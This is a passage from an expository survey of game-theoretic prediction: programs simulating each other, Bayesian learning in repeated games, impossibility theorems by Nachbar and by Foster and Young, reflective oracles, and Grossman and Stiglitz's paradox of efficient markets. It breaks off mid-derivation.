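Programs that simulate each other can avoid an endless regress by sharing a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below a threshold ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the others with shortened lists, made by removing one or more numbers from the top. Each level of simulation is then closer to the first number below ε, so every branch must stop. The programs also have to store and reuse results, because otherwise their expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though they are certain to stop.

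Simulation can sustain any outcome the players could reach by coordinating their choices, if they have a shared list and each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without the list, simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which three pirates split 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability ¾. Each of the others then sees a defection in simulation at most ¾ of the time. Without shared random numbers, their simulations are independent, so both hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The defector averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the average is still 10.66. Cooper and colleagues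 prove that full cooperation can't be an equilibrium in this game for programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, provided they don't punish anyone by running forever.

Agents that simulate each other can still reach bad outcomes. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves that if players can jointly simulate their situation, including the simulations inside it, the game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the original. Repeated games can have equilibria that are worse for everyone than those of the original game.

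Programs may see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, equilibria in which neither player chooses a program at random can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

They also gave eight programs incomplete information about which of the eight they were facing. In one version, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent likely to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The outcomes of a few matches are still unknown, because they depend on whether one program can prove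 that another's search fails. The sharpness of the threshold depends on an assumption about these matches.

### Language models that read and write programs

In 2013, an open tournament let programs read each other's source code. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

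Language models are much better at such analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness. The test involved no regress, because the opponent never reacted.

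Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play each other, and rewrite them nine times. Each program could read its opponent's current code during play, and each agent could read the opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, but a GPT-4o judge found that all but 9.9 per cent of the later programs responded to the opponent's previous one. The agents had largely shifted from predicting during games to predicting between them. This avoids the regress because the program they read is already finished, but the opponent may replace it before the next game.

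Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary prose. In each round, one player either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all, and a language model makes the decision after reading both players' strategies. One of the nine strategies, called Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Two copies of Mirror could both share or both keep the money without contradiction. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that they would share, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Across all 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 97.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3 per cent.

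Glass attributes the choice between the two solutions to the judge, since nothing in Mirror's text determines it. Mirror won the tournament with 59.1 points. If the judge had chosen the other solution for the two copies and changed nothing else, Mirror would have scored 56.3 and tied for third place.

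## Rational players who try to learn each other's behaviour

Mirror and its opponents could read each other's strategies, but card players and rival firms usually have to infer them from past moves. Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players play the same game round after round and see what everyone did. A strategy in such a game gives the probability of each possible next move after any history of play. Players learn to predict an opponent if their forecasts of these probabilities become accurate, even if the moves themselves are random.

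### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that rational players can learn each other's behaviour if their initial beliefs meet one condition. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, the player applies Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that made the observed moves more likely. The player always chooses a best response to these beliefs and values later payoffs less than earlier ones.

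A player's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using. Kalai and Lehrer show that if both players' beliefs meet this condition, the players eventually predict each other accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The bound on Solomonoff's predictor helps to explain why. Suppose Even initially gives Odd's real strategy a probability of 1/1,024. Over the whole game, Even's total penalty can be at most 10 points higher than that of someone who knew the strategy. Badly wrong forecasts add to this excess on average, so they must eventually become rare. Players who choose best responses to nearly correct forecasts are close to equilibrium by definition.

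The players may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. A firm that never cuts its price, for example, may forever misjudge how a rival would react to a cut. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this research, explains that the observed play nevertheless approaches that of some equilibrium. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that this equilibrium may be only approximate, because play can stay far from that of every exact equilibrium.

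Some beliefs contain a grain of truth automatically. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example from Kalai and Lehrer about a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other either to cooperate forever or to cooperate until some unknown round and then defect for good. Each also expects any defection to make the other defect from then on. The best response to these beliefs has the same form, so it is one of the strategies that the other player already considers possible.

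### Best responses that fall outside the beliefs

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games a player's best response to their own beliefs is a strategy that the opponent has ruled out. Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies repeatedly, where Even wins if the pennies match and Odd wins if they differ. Each believes the other is tossing a biased coin, and at first considers every bias equally likely. After 100 rounds, Odd has shown heads 52 times and Even 47 times. Even now expects heads and plays heads to match it, while Odd expects tails and plays heads to differ. Each player is choosing according to the other's past play, but both had assumed that the other's choices were coin tosses unaffected by earlier rounds.

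| | Forecast that the other will show heads | Best response | What the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 53/102, or 52% | heads | heads |
| Odd | 48/102, or 47% | heads | heads |

Even wants to match and Odd wants to differ, so both show heads with certainty, and both forecasts are wrong by about 50 percentage points. Each player considered only coin tosses possible, but both choose their moves based on a count of the other's past moves.

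Economists call this way of playing *fictitious play*. The players may never notice their mistake. Nachbar points out that in matching pennies each player typically comes to believe the other is tossing a fair coin, and the long-run frequencies match that belief.

Broader beliefs do not solve the problem. If each player believes the other remembers only the last ten rounds, for example, the best response requires a longer memory. Nachbar's general argument applies to sets of strategies that contain simple variations of their members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Let s be any strategy in Even's set that never randomises. Odd's set then contains a strategy that computes s's next move and plays the opposite. If Even's beliefs allow Even to learn to predict every strategy in Odd's set, Even would eventually foresee losing to that strategy and stop playing s, so s was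 not a best response.

Including strategies that randomise does not help either. If a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might end up following, and Nachbar assumes that the set contains at least one of those. The set of all possible strategies would include the best response, but Oakes and Dawid's example shows that no player can learn to predict every strategy in it.

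Nachbar's theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are. It covers other games if the players are sufficiently impatient and neither has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised it. The theorem shows that broad, cautious beliefs do not guarantee that players will predict each other, though players do succeed if they start with matching beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues nevertheless construct a broad set of strategies that contains its own best responses, by giving every player access to an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

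Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires too much, because players need to predict only opponents who are also playing well. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day, and each must keep left or right. A driver who always did the opposite of what the other did would crash every day, so a rational driver need not prepare for such an opponent. Norman proves that learning can succeed in many such coordination games.

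The argument fails for matching pennies, because Odd plays perfectly by doing the opposite of what Even does. Norman separates the two kinds of game by what players would get if they committed to a definite action and the opponent then chose a best response. If a matching pair is worth 1 and a mismatch −1 to both drivers, a driver who commits to keeping left gets 1. In matching pennies, Even would get −1 by committing to heads, although flipping a fair coin guarantees an average of 0. The impossibility remains when every player would get less by committing than the lowest payoff an opponent could otherwise force on them.

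Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Norman's result to language-model agents that randomly sample a guess about the opponent from their beliefs and respond to it. Kang proves that these agents approach a Nash equilibrium, but assumes that their beliefs contain a grain of truth and excludes games like rock-paper-scissors.

### Matching pennies for prizes

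*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proved that if players in matching pennies are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, no set of beliefs or way of learning, with or without Bayes' rule, lets rational players learn to predict each other. The paper illustrates this with a game in which the loser of each round buys the winner a snack.

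| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | Odd buys Even an ice-cream cone | Even buys Odd a Coke |
| Even: tails | Even buys Odd a bag of chips | Odd buys Even a milkshake |

The players play once a day. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each snack. If the prize were always a dollar, both would know that the equilibrium is to toss fair coins. Suppose instead that losing costs Odd $1, and that Odd values a Coke at $1 and a bag of chips at $1.20. Odd is then indifferent between heads and tails only if Even shows heads with probability 2.2/4.2, or about 52.4 per cent. In equilibrium, Even must therefore use a probability that depends on how much Odd likes chips, which Even does not know.

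If players care only about today's snack, they cannot both make even approximately right forecasts unless at least one of them randomises. In Foster and Young's example, Odd has alternated tails and heads for ten days. Even forecasts tails for the eleventh day and therefore plays tails. But if Odd is a good predictor too, Odd foresees this and plays heads, so Even's forecast is wrong. This is the same contradiction that arises between two programs that play matching pennies.

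A strictly rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same. Suppose that the first ten days lead Odd to forecast heads from Even with probability 0.52. If a bag of chips is worth v dollars to Odd, heads is worth −0.52 + 0.48v and tails is worth 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. These are equal only if

v = 0.56/0.48 = 1.1666…

If v is a random draw from a continuous range, the probability that it has exactly this value is zero.

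The probability that Odd is ever indifferent is zero, however many days they play. Each forecast would make Odd indifferent at only one exact value of v. Each day has four possible outcomes, so there are finitely many possible histories of any given length, and each history leads Odd to a single forecast. That forecast can't depend on Odd's own tastes, because Even doesn't know them and so can't act on them. The values of v that would ever make Odd indifferent therefore form a list, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on any list of single points. The same is true of Even. Foster and Young credit the first argument of this kind to James Jordan, who made it in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

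So both players choose a definite action every day, and one of them loses. The loser must have given the winner's actual move a probability of at most about one half, or they would have chosen the other action. Every day, therefore, the loser's forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points or more. This is the most severe kind of failure, in which a player does not even know the probabilities.

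Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not help here because, with a continuous range of tastes, Odd has infinitely many possible ways to play, and Even may give each of them a probability of zero. *Belief Learning* explains that players in such games keep learning about each other's tastes, but never learn enough to determine the next move.

### The conditions of the theorem

Foster and Young's theorem has four conditions:

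- Two players repeat a game that is nearly zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the underlying zero-sum game, both players use all their actions with positive probability.
- Before the first round, a small random amount from a continuous range changes each payoff. Both players know how likely the different amounts are, but each knows only their own payoffs.
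- Both players are strictly rational. They always choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given their forecasts. They may care about the future to any degree, or not at all, as long as they value later rewards less than earlier ones.
- Their forecasts depend only on the moves they have observed.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for all initial beliefs and all learning rules that meet these conditions, even if each player draws exactly the right conclusions about the other's likely payoffs from the history.

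Foster and Young measure failure by the mean-square forecast error. Each day they square the difference between the forecast probability and the probability that the opponent actually uses, then average the results over all days so far. A player learns to predict if this average approaches zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts if they become rare enough. In the snack game, the loser's squared error is at least about 0.25 every day, so the two players' averages always add up to about 0.25 or more and cannot both approach zero. This test is harder to pass than calibration, which a player might achieve here by always forecasting 50 per cent.

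A weaker version of the theorem also covers any game with finitely many players and actions. If the random changes to the payoffs are normally distributed, they can be large enough to turn any such game into one like matching pennies, so there is a positive probability that a player never learns to predict. This probability may be tiny, so we can conclude little about most games from this result.

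### When players care about the future

The argument about the snack game does not extend directly to patient players. They might agree through their moves to take turns winning, and their play would then be predictable and involve no randomising. A patient player also chooses between plans for the whole future, so a simple equation for today's payoffs is no longer enough to determine whether the player is indifferent. Foster and Young overcome both difficulties by assuming that both players learn to predict each other and deriving a contradiction.

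If both players learn, their forecasts must eventually become very likely to be almost right for the next 50 rounds, or for any other number of rounds. From then on, each player can get an average of about zero by tossing a fair coin every round, so neither expects less than that. But their payoffs add up to almost zero and their forecasts are almost right, so neither can expect much more than zero. This rules out any arrangement that benefits both players, such as taking turns.

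Suppose Even were almost certain to play heads in the next round. Odd would foresee this, win the round by playing tails, and toss a fair coin in every later round. This strategy would be worth noticeably more than zero to Odd, which contradicts the previous step. So Even must randomise in the next round, and so must Odd. Repeating the argument shows that both must randomise in all 50 rounds.

Even is willing to do this only if playing heads for 50 rounds is worth exactly as much as playing tails for 50 rounds, assuming Even plays as well as possible afterwards. Suppose Even values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. The first 50 rounds then account for about 99.5 per cent of the future's total value. If we add a small amount to both of Even's payoffs from heads, the plan that starts with heads gains almost all of that amount, while the plan that starts with tails gains almost nothing.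 Only one such amount can make the two plans equal, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting it. There are again only as many cases as there are finite histories, so the total probability is still zero.

The same contradiction shows that the players do not come close to equilibrium. When the random amounts are small, both players randomise in every round of every equilibrium of the repeated game, so to stay close to an equilibrium they would also have to randomise for many rounds in a row.

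### Ways round the theorem

The theorem need not hold if the players' payoffs come from a finite list instead of a continuous range. According to *Belief Learning*, if there is a positive probability that the payoffs are exactly those of ordinary matching pennies, strictly rational players can learn to predict each other. If those turn out to be the payoffs, both players end up choosing heads or tails at random with nearly equal probability.

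An outside observer may see regular behaviour even when all four conditions hold, because the observer measures only how often each move occurs. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) credits Julia Robinson with proving in 1951 that the frequencies of moves converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Lloyd Shapley with showing that they need not do so in other games. Robinson's result concerns fictitious play, in which each player wrongly assumes that the other chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities. The observer can therefore forecast the frequencies accurately while the players mispredict each other's moves.

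Players can also choose each action as often as they would in equilibrium without being in equilibrium. Suppose that two people both want their pennies to match, but they always show opposite sides and both switch every round. Each shows heads half the time, as in an equilibrium where both toss fair coins, but their pennies never match, whereas in that equilibrium they would match half the time. Problems like this led Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, to redefine what it means for play to converge to a mixed equilibrium.

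Other replies drop the assumption of strict rationality. With a forecast of 0.52 and chips worth $1.20, Odd expects 5.6 cents from heads and 4 cents from tails. A strictly rational Odd must play heads every time to gain the extra 1.6 cents. If Odd ignored differences of less than 2 cents, Odd could toss a coin, and Even could learn the coin's probabilities. The theorem therefore depends on precision that real players probably lack.

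Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who are almost rational. Each holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, tests it frequently against recent moves, and replaces it when it fails. According to the 2002 working paper, for any small ε, the players' strategies can be within ε of an equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time. Players whose best response depends on what the opponent does also learn to predict the opponent to within ε.

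In *Learning with Hazy Beliefs*, players remain rational but their beliefs contain a small random component, which is enough for them to come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any finite game, whatever their initial beliefs. This drops the condition that forecasts depend only on observed moves. Suppose Odd's forecast varies at random between 0.51 and 0.53. With chips at $1.20, Odd's best response is heads if the forecast is below about 0.524 and tails if it is above, so Odd plays heads about 69 per cent of the time. Odd always chooses the better action given the forecast, but Even cannot see the forecast, so Odd's moves are random from Even's point of view.

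Players can also choose their actions without forecasts. One way is to follow a no-regret rule, which in the long run does as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if all players use such rules, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could do better on average by switching to one fixed action.

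This is a weaker standard than Nash equilibrium, because the players' moves can depend on each other. For example, two people who want to match might both show heads on odd days and tails on even days. Neither would gain by switching to a fixed action, which would match only half the time. But two players who choose independently cannot produce these overall frequencies, with both showing heads half the time and both showing tails the other half. Rules of this kind drop the condition that players choose best responses to their forecasts.

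Some regret-based rules can still bring players close to a Nash equilibrium. *Regret Testing* describes simple rules that don't use the opponent's moves or payoffs. In any finite two-person game, players who follow these rules come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in their round-by-round behaviour, without knowing that they have an opponent.

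## Reflective oracles and consistent mutual prediction

Regret-based rules can bring players close to equilibrium without any mutual prediction. Another line of research keeps rational players who predict each other, and gives them an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can settle by itself. A halting oracle determines whether any ordinary program will stop. Giving one to both players doesn't help them predict each other, because each player is then a program that uses a halting oracle, and the oracle covers only ordinary programs.

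*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given value p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random, with a fresh draw each time. An oracle that follows these rules for every question is a *reflective oracle*.

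### A program that does the opposite

Let M be a program that obtains its own text by Kleene's method and queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half. M outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that M outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
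| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. The oracle must answer yes with probability 0.5, and M then outputs 1 with probability 0.5. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3, and M would output 1 with probability 0.7.

M still does the opposite of every answer it receives. This breaks no rule, because the rules concern M's probability and not its output on one occasion. The oracle must answer yes for any threshold below one half, such as 0.49, and no for any threshold above it, such as 0.51, so other programs can determine M's probability as precisely as they like.

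Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The version of the oracle that Wyeth and colleagues use assigns the output 1 some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.7. It therefore has an answer for every program without revealing which programs stop. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

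### Why such an oracle exists

For a finite set of questions, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that consistent answers exist. The proof assumes that the programs ask the oracle only questions in the set, and that each program can ask at most a fixed number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues assign each question to its own player in a game, who chooses yes or no. If the question is whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, choosing no gives the player a payoff of p, and choosing yes gives a payoff equal to M's actual probability of outputting 1. The best response is yes if that probability is above p, no if it is below, and any mixture if the two are equal. These are exactly the oracle's rules, so the answers in any Nash equilibrium follow them.

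The proof has to handle programs that ask the same question several times and get independent answers, because a player makes only one choice. For example, a program might ask the same question about itself three times and output the opposite of the majority answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, this program outputs 1 with probability 1 − 3x² + 2x³, which is one half when x is one half. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore add copies of each player. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against an extra opponent, which forces it to use the same probabilities as the original. The game for the example program has seven players.

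The original proof covers infinitely many questions but gives no way of finding the answers. Leike and colleagues found a method that works in stages. At stage k, it considers the first k questions on a list, runs each program for at most k steps, and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. This leaves finitely many sets of answers, so a program can check which are consistent so far. It chooses one, refines it at the next stage, and goes back to try another if no refinement works. Every answer eventually settles, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but the program can't detect when an answer has settled.

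### Players who consult the same oracle

With a reflective oracle, an agent can choose between two actions by asking a single question. The agent first scales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. It then writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (expected payoff from heads − expected payoff from tails),

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. It plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if the answer is no.

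In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so the formula gives q. Even therefore asks the oracle whether Odd is more likely to show heads than tails. By the same calculation, Odd asks whether Even is more likely to show tails than heads. If either answer were certain, the other would be too, and the losing player would do better by switching, so the answers would be inconsistent. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it answers each question with a fair coin toss, so both players show heads half the time. All the randomness comes from the oracle. Neither program runs the other, so the regress of mutual simulation doesn't arise.

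Fallenstein and colleagues prove that any group of agents who choose this way plays a Nash equilibrium. An agent does not need a list of the other players, because it treats them as an ordinary part of its environment.

The oracle also settles ties between payoffs, which a program that only approximates them may never detect. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, shows that the same difficulty can defeat a contrarian market, because a program that can only approximate a trader's position can't always tell whether that position is exactly zero. Svozil constructs a trader of this kind who gains in at least one period on every price path that a program can generate from rises and falls of a fixed percentage.

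### Beliefs that include equally capable players

The agents described so far know each other's programs. An agent that has to learn about its opponents needs beliefs that allow for opponents as capable as itself, and such beliefs are hard to construct. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that forecasts its surroundings by Solomonoff's method and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so it assigns no probability to meeting another AIXI.

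Leike and colleagues find this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. The problem occurs even with small sets of strategies. Kalai and Lehrer's set for the prisoner's dilemma contains its own best responses, but no longer does if we add tit for tat.

Leike and colleagues' solution is the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. These programs can be listed, so an agent can give each one positive weight. With the oracle's help, one of the listed programs can produce forecasts at least as good as the weighted average of them all, up to a fixed penalty. (Solomonoff's average, by contrast, is not one of the predictors it combines.) A program can plan a best response to these forecasts by asking the oracle further questions, so the best response is also in the set. The agents' beliefs therefore contain a grain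 of truth.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the game, and did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues supply a solution, showing that in any computable repeated game, players who start with beliefs over the whole set and always choose best responses eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care little about the future, each ends up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't involve randomising.

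Players who must learn the game while playing it may fail to do so if they only best-respond to their beliefs, because a player who believes that an untried action could be disastrous may never try it and find out otherwise. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If every player does this, then in any computable game and for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The players need not know at first that other players exist. The strategies are also limit-computable, so a program can approximate them.

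### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's theorem both seem to rule this out. Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither does.

The set of reflective-oracle strategies violates Nachbar's assumption that, for every randomising strategy, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that the randomising one might end up following. Consider a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is somewhere on the list, and in the round matching its position it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes, so the contrary strategy can't end up following it. The contrary strategy is also on the list. If it is number 5,000, then in round 5,000 it must do the opposite of itself, and like M it can do so only by choosing at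 random.

Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues consider only payoffs that a program can calculate, such as $1.20. These payoffs can be put in a list, and a random draw from the range will almost certainly miss everything on it, so they could all be exceptions to the theorem.

The oracle makes these exceptions possible. With chips at $1.20 in the snack game, Odd randomises only if the forecast that Even will show heads is exactly 2.2/4.2, a value that the forecasts in Foster and Young's proof almost certainly miss. With the oracle, Odd's forecast combines the forecasts of all programs that have access to it, including some that may never stop. The oracle sets the probabilities for those that don't stop, which is enough to make the combined forecast exactly 2.2/4.2.

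Nothing adjusts a real player's beliefs to the exact point of indifference in this way, but a player who ignores tiny differences doesn't need this.

### Learning only part of a pattern

The grain-of-truth condition concerns an opponent's entire strategy, but a predictor may need to learn only part of it. Suppose every second digit of a sequence repeats the digit before it, while the other digits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even the repetition if someone uses its forecasts to choose the other digits.

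*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a version of the predictor with a reflective oracle always learns the rule. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that gives each repeated digit probability 1 and copies the predictor's forecasts for the free digits. The oracle makes those forecasts available to other programs, so the rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses. If the rival's starting weight is 1/2¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total penalty can exceed the rival's by at most 100 points. The two receive identical penalties on the free digits, so the predictor's penalty on the repeated digits is at most 100 points. Giving a repeated digit a probability below one half adds more than a point, so this happens fewer than 100 times in an infinite sequence.

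Kusum uses similar rivals to prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it rained too often after forecasts near 40 per cent, a rival that raised those forecasts slightly would outperform the predictor by an unbounded margin, which is impossible. This standard of calibration groups nearby forecasts together, as Foster and Hart's continuous calibration does, so the predictor meets it even on Oakes and Dawid's sequence.

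### Agents that predict themselves

Most of the players in this theory forecast the rest of the world and treat their own behaviour separately. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that also forecast their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that covers both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs after each of its own actions, as it does after each observation, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

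This changes the prisoner's dilemma. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator nothing. Suppose that an agent gives probability s to facing an exact copy, which will do whatever the agent does. Any other opponent cooperates with probability c regardless. The agent's expected rewards are

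2s + 2(1 − s)c from cooperating, and 1 + 2(1 − s)c from defecting.

The terms with c cancel, so the agent should cooperate if s is above one half.

This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes. A causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents reason causally, so they would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation, and partly because it uses conditional probabilities, which current AI models also estimate. The first reason will not persuade causal decision theorists, who deny that cooperating with a copy is rational.

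Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* in repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent chooses a best response to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. As with Kalai and Lehrer's players, the beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, an agent might keep cooperating because it wrongly believes that its opponent would defect whenever the agent did.

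Meulemans and colleagues also argue that agents should expect to meet others like themselves, because worlds with similar agents are simpler to describe. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, a world with the agent and a copy takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions gives the copy far more weight than any single unrelated opponent. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ unrelated opponents of that length, and their combined weight is roughly comparable to the copy's. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that s is above one half, and the agent may need evidence that its opponent is similar.

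Knowing that an opponent is similar also helps less when the players need to act differently, as the language models choosing between two roads needed to.

Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, to ensure that their agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The inductor is a predictor for universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues compare it to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another, which also makes forecasts without simulating anyone. The comparison has limits, because a trained network is an ordinary program and its forecasts need not be consistent with how agents that use it react.

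### What the oracle requires

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, even to within one third. If one could, a program T could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer yes when asked whether T outputs 1 with probability above one half. T could then output 0 if the result was above one half, and 1 otherwise. T is deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0 or 1, and T would do the opposite of what the oracle answered. Programs that query the oracle can't contradict it this way, because they receive a random answer and not its probability. Approximating the oracle for a fixed time doesn't avoid the problem, because the approximation is an ordinary program that another program can copy and contradict.

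All the players must also use the same oracle. The two drivers who meet on a narrow road have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for each equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If one driver's oracle produces "both left" and the other's produces "both right", each driver is certain but wrong about what the other will do, and they crash even though both oracles are reflective.

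A shared oracle prevents the crash by fixing in advance which equilibrium the drivers will play, a choice their preferences don't explain. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent can also use its own oracle to predict surroundings that don't use one.

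The players learn to predict the probability of an action. If the drivers' oracle produces "both left", that probability is 1, so predicting it amounts to predicting the action itself. In matching pennies, the player called Even still can't predict the opponent's next penny.

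## Competing forecasters and the paradox of efficient markets

Unlike users of a reflective oracle, who get answers for free, real forecasters usually pay for their information, and in a financial market they also risk revealing it when they trade. A trader who learns that a company is worth more than its share price buys shares, which raises the price, and other traders can infer from the rise that someone has good news. In an informationally efficient market, prices reflect all the information that traders hold, so traders could learn as much from watching the price as from doing the research.

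Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), argued that market prices cannot reflect all available information if that information costs money to gather. If the price reflected everything researchers had found, people who paid for research would do no better than people who only looked at the price. They would stop paying, and the price would no longer reflect any research. But then a lone researcher would have a large advantage, and people would start paying again.

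### Balancing the cost of information against its value

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that pays u = θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders see θ and the price, while uninformed traders see only the price but know from long experience how prices relate to payoffs. The "noise" in the model is the supply of the risky asset, which varies at random and which uninformed traders can't observe. A high price may therefore mean that informed traders have good news, or only that few shares are for sale.

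Each trader's utility is −e^(−aW), where W is final wealth and a measures aversion to risk. All the random quantities have normal distributions, so a trader values an uncertain gain at its mean minus a/2 times its variance. Let σ² be the variance of ε, and suppose for simplicity that the safe asset pays no interest. An informed trader who buys X units at price P expects to gain X(θ − P), with variance X²σ². The best choice is X = (θ − P)/(aσ²), which is worth (θ − P)²/(2aσ²) to the trader and multiplies the trader's utility by

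e^(−(θ − P)²/2σ²).

An uninformed trader makes the same calculation with less information. The price suggests some average payoff m and leaves an uncertainty about θ with variance h, so the total variance is σ² + h and the uninformed trader's factor is

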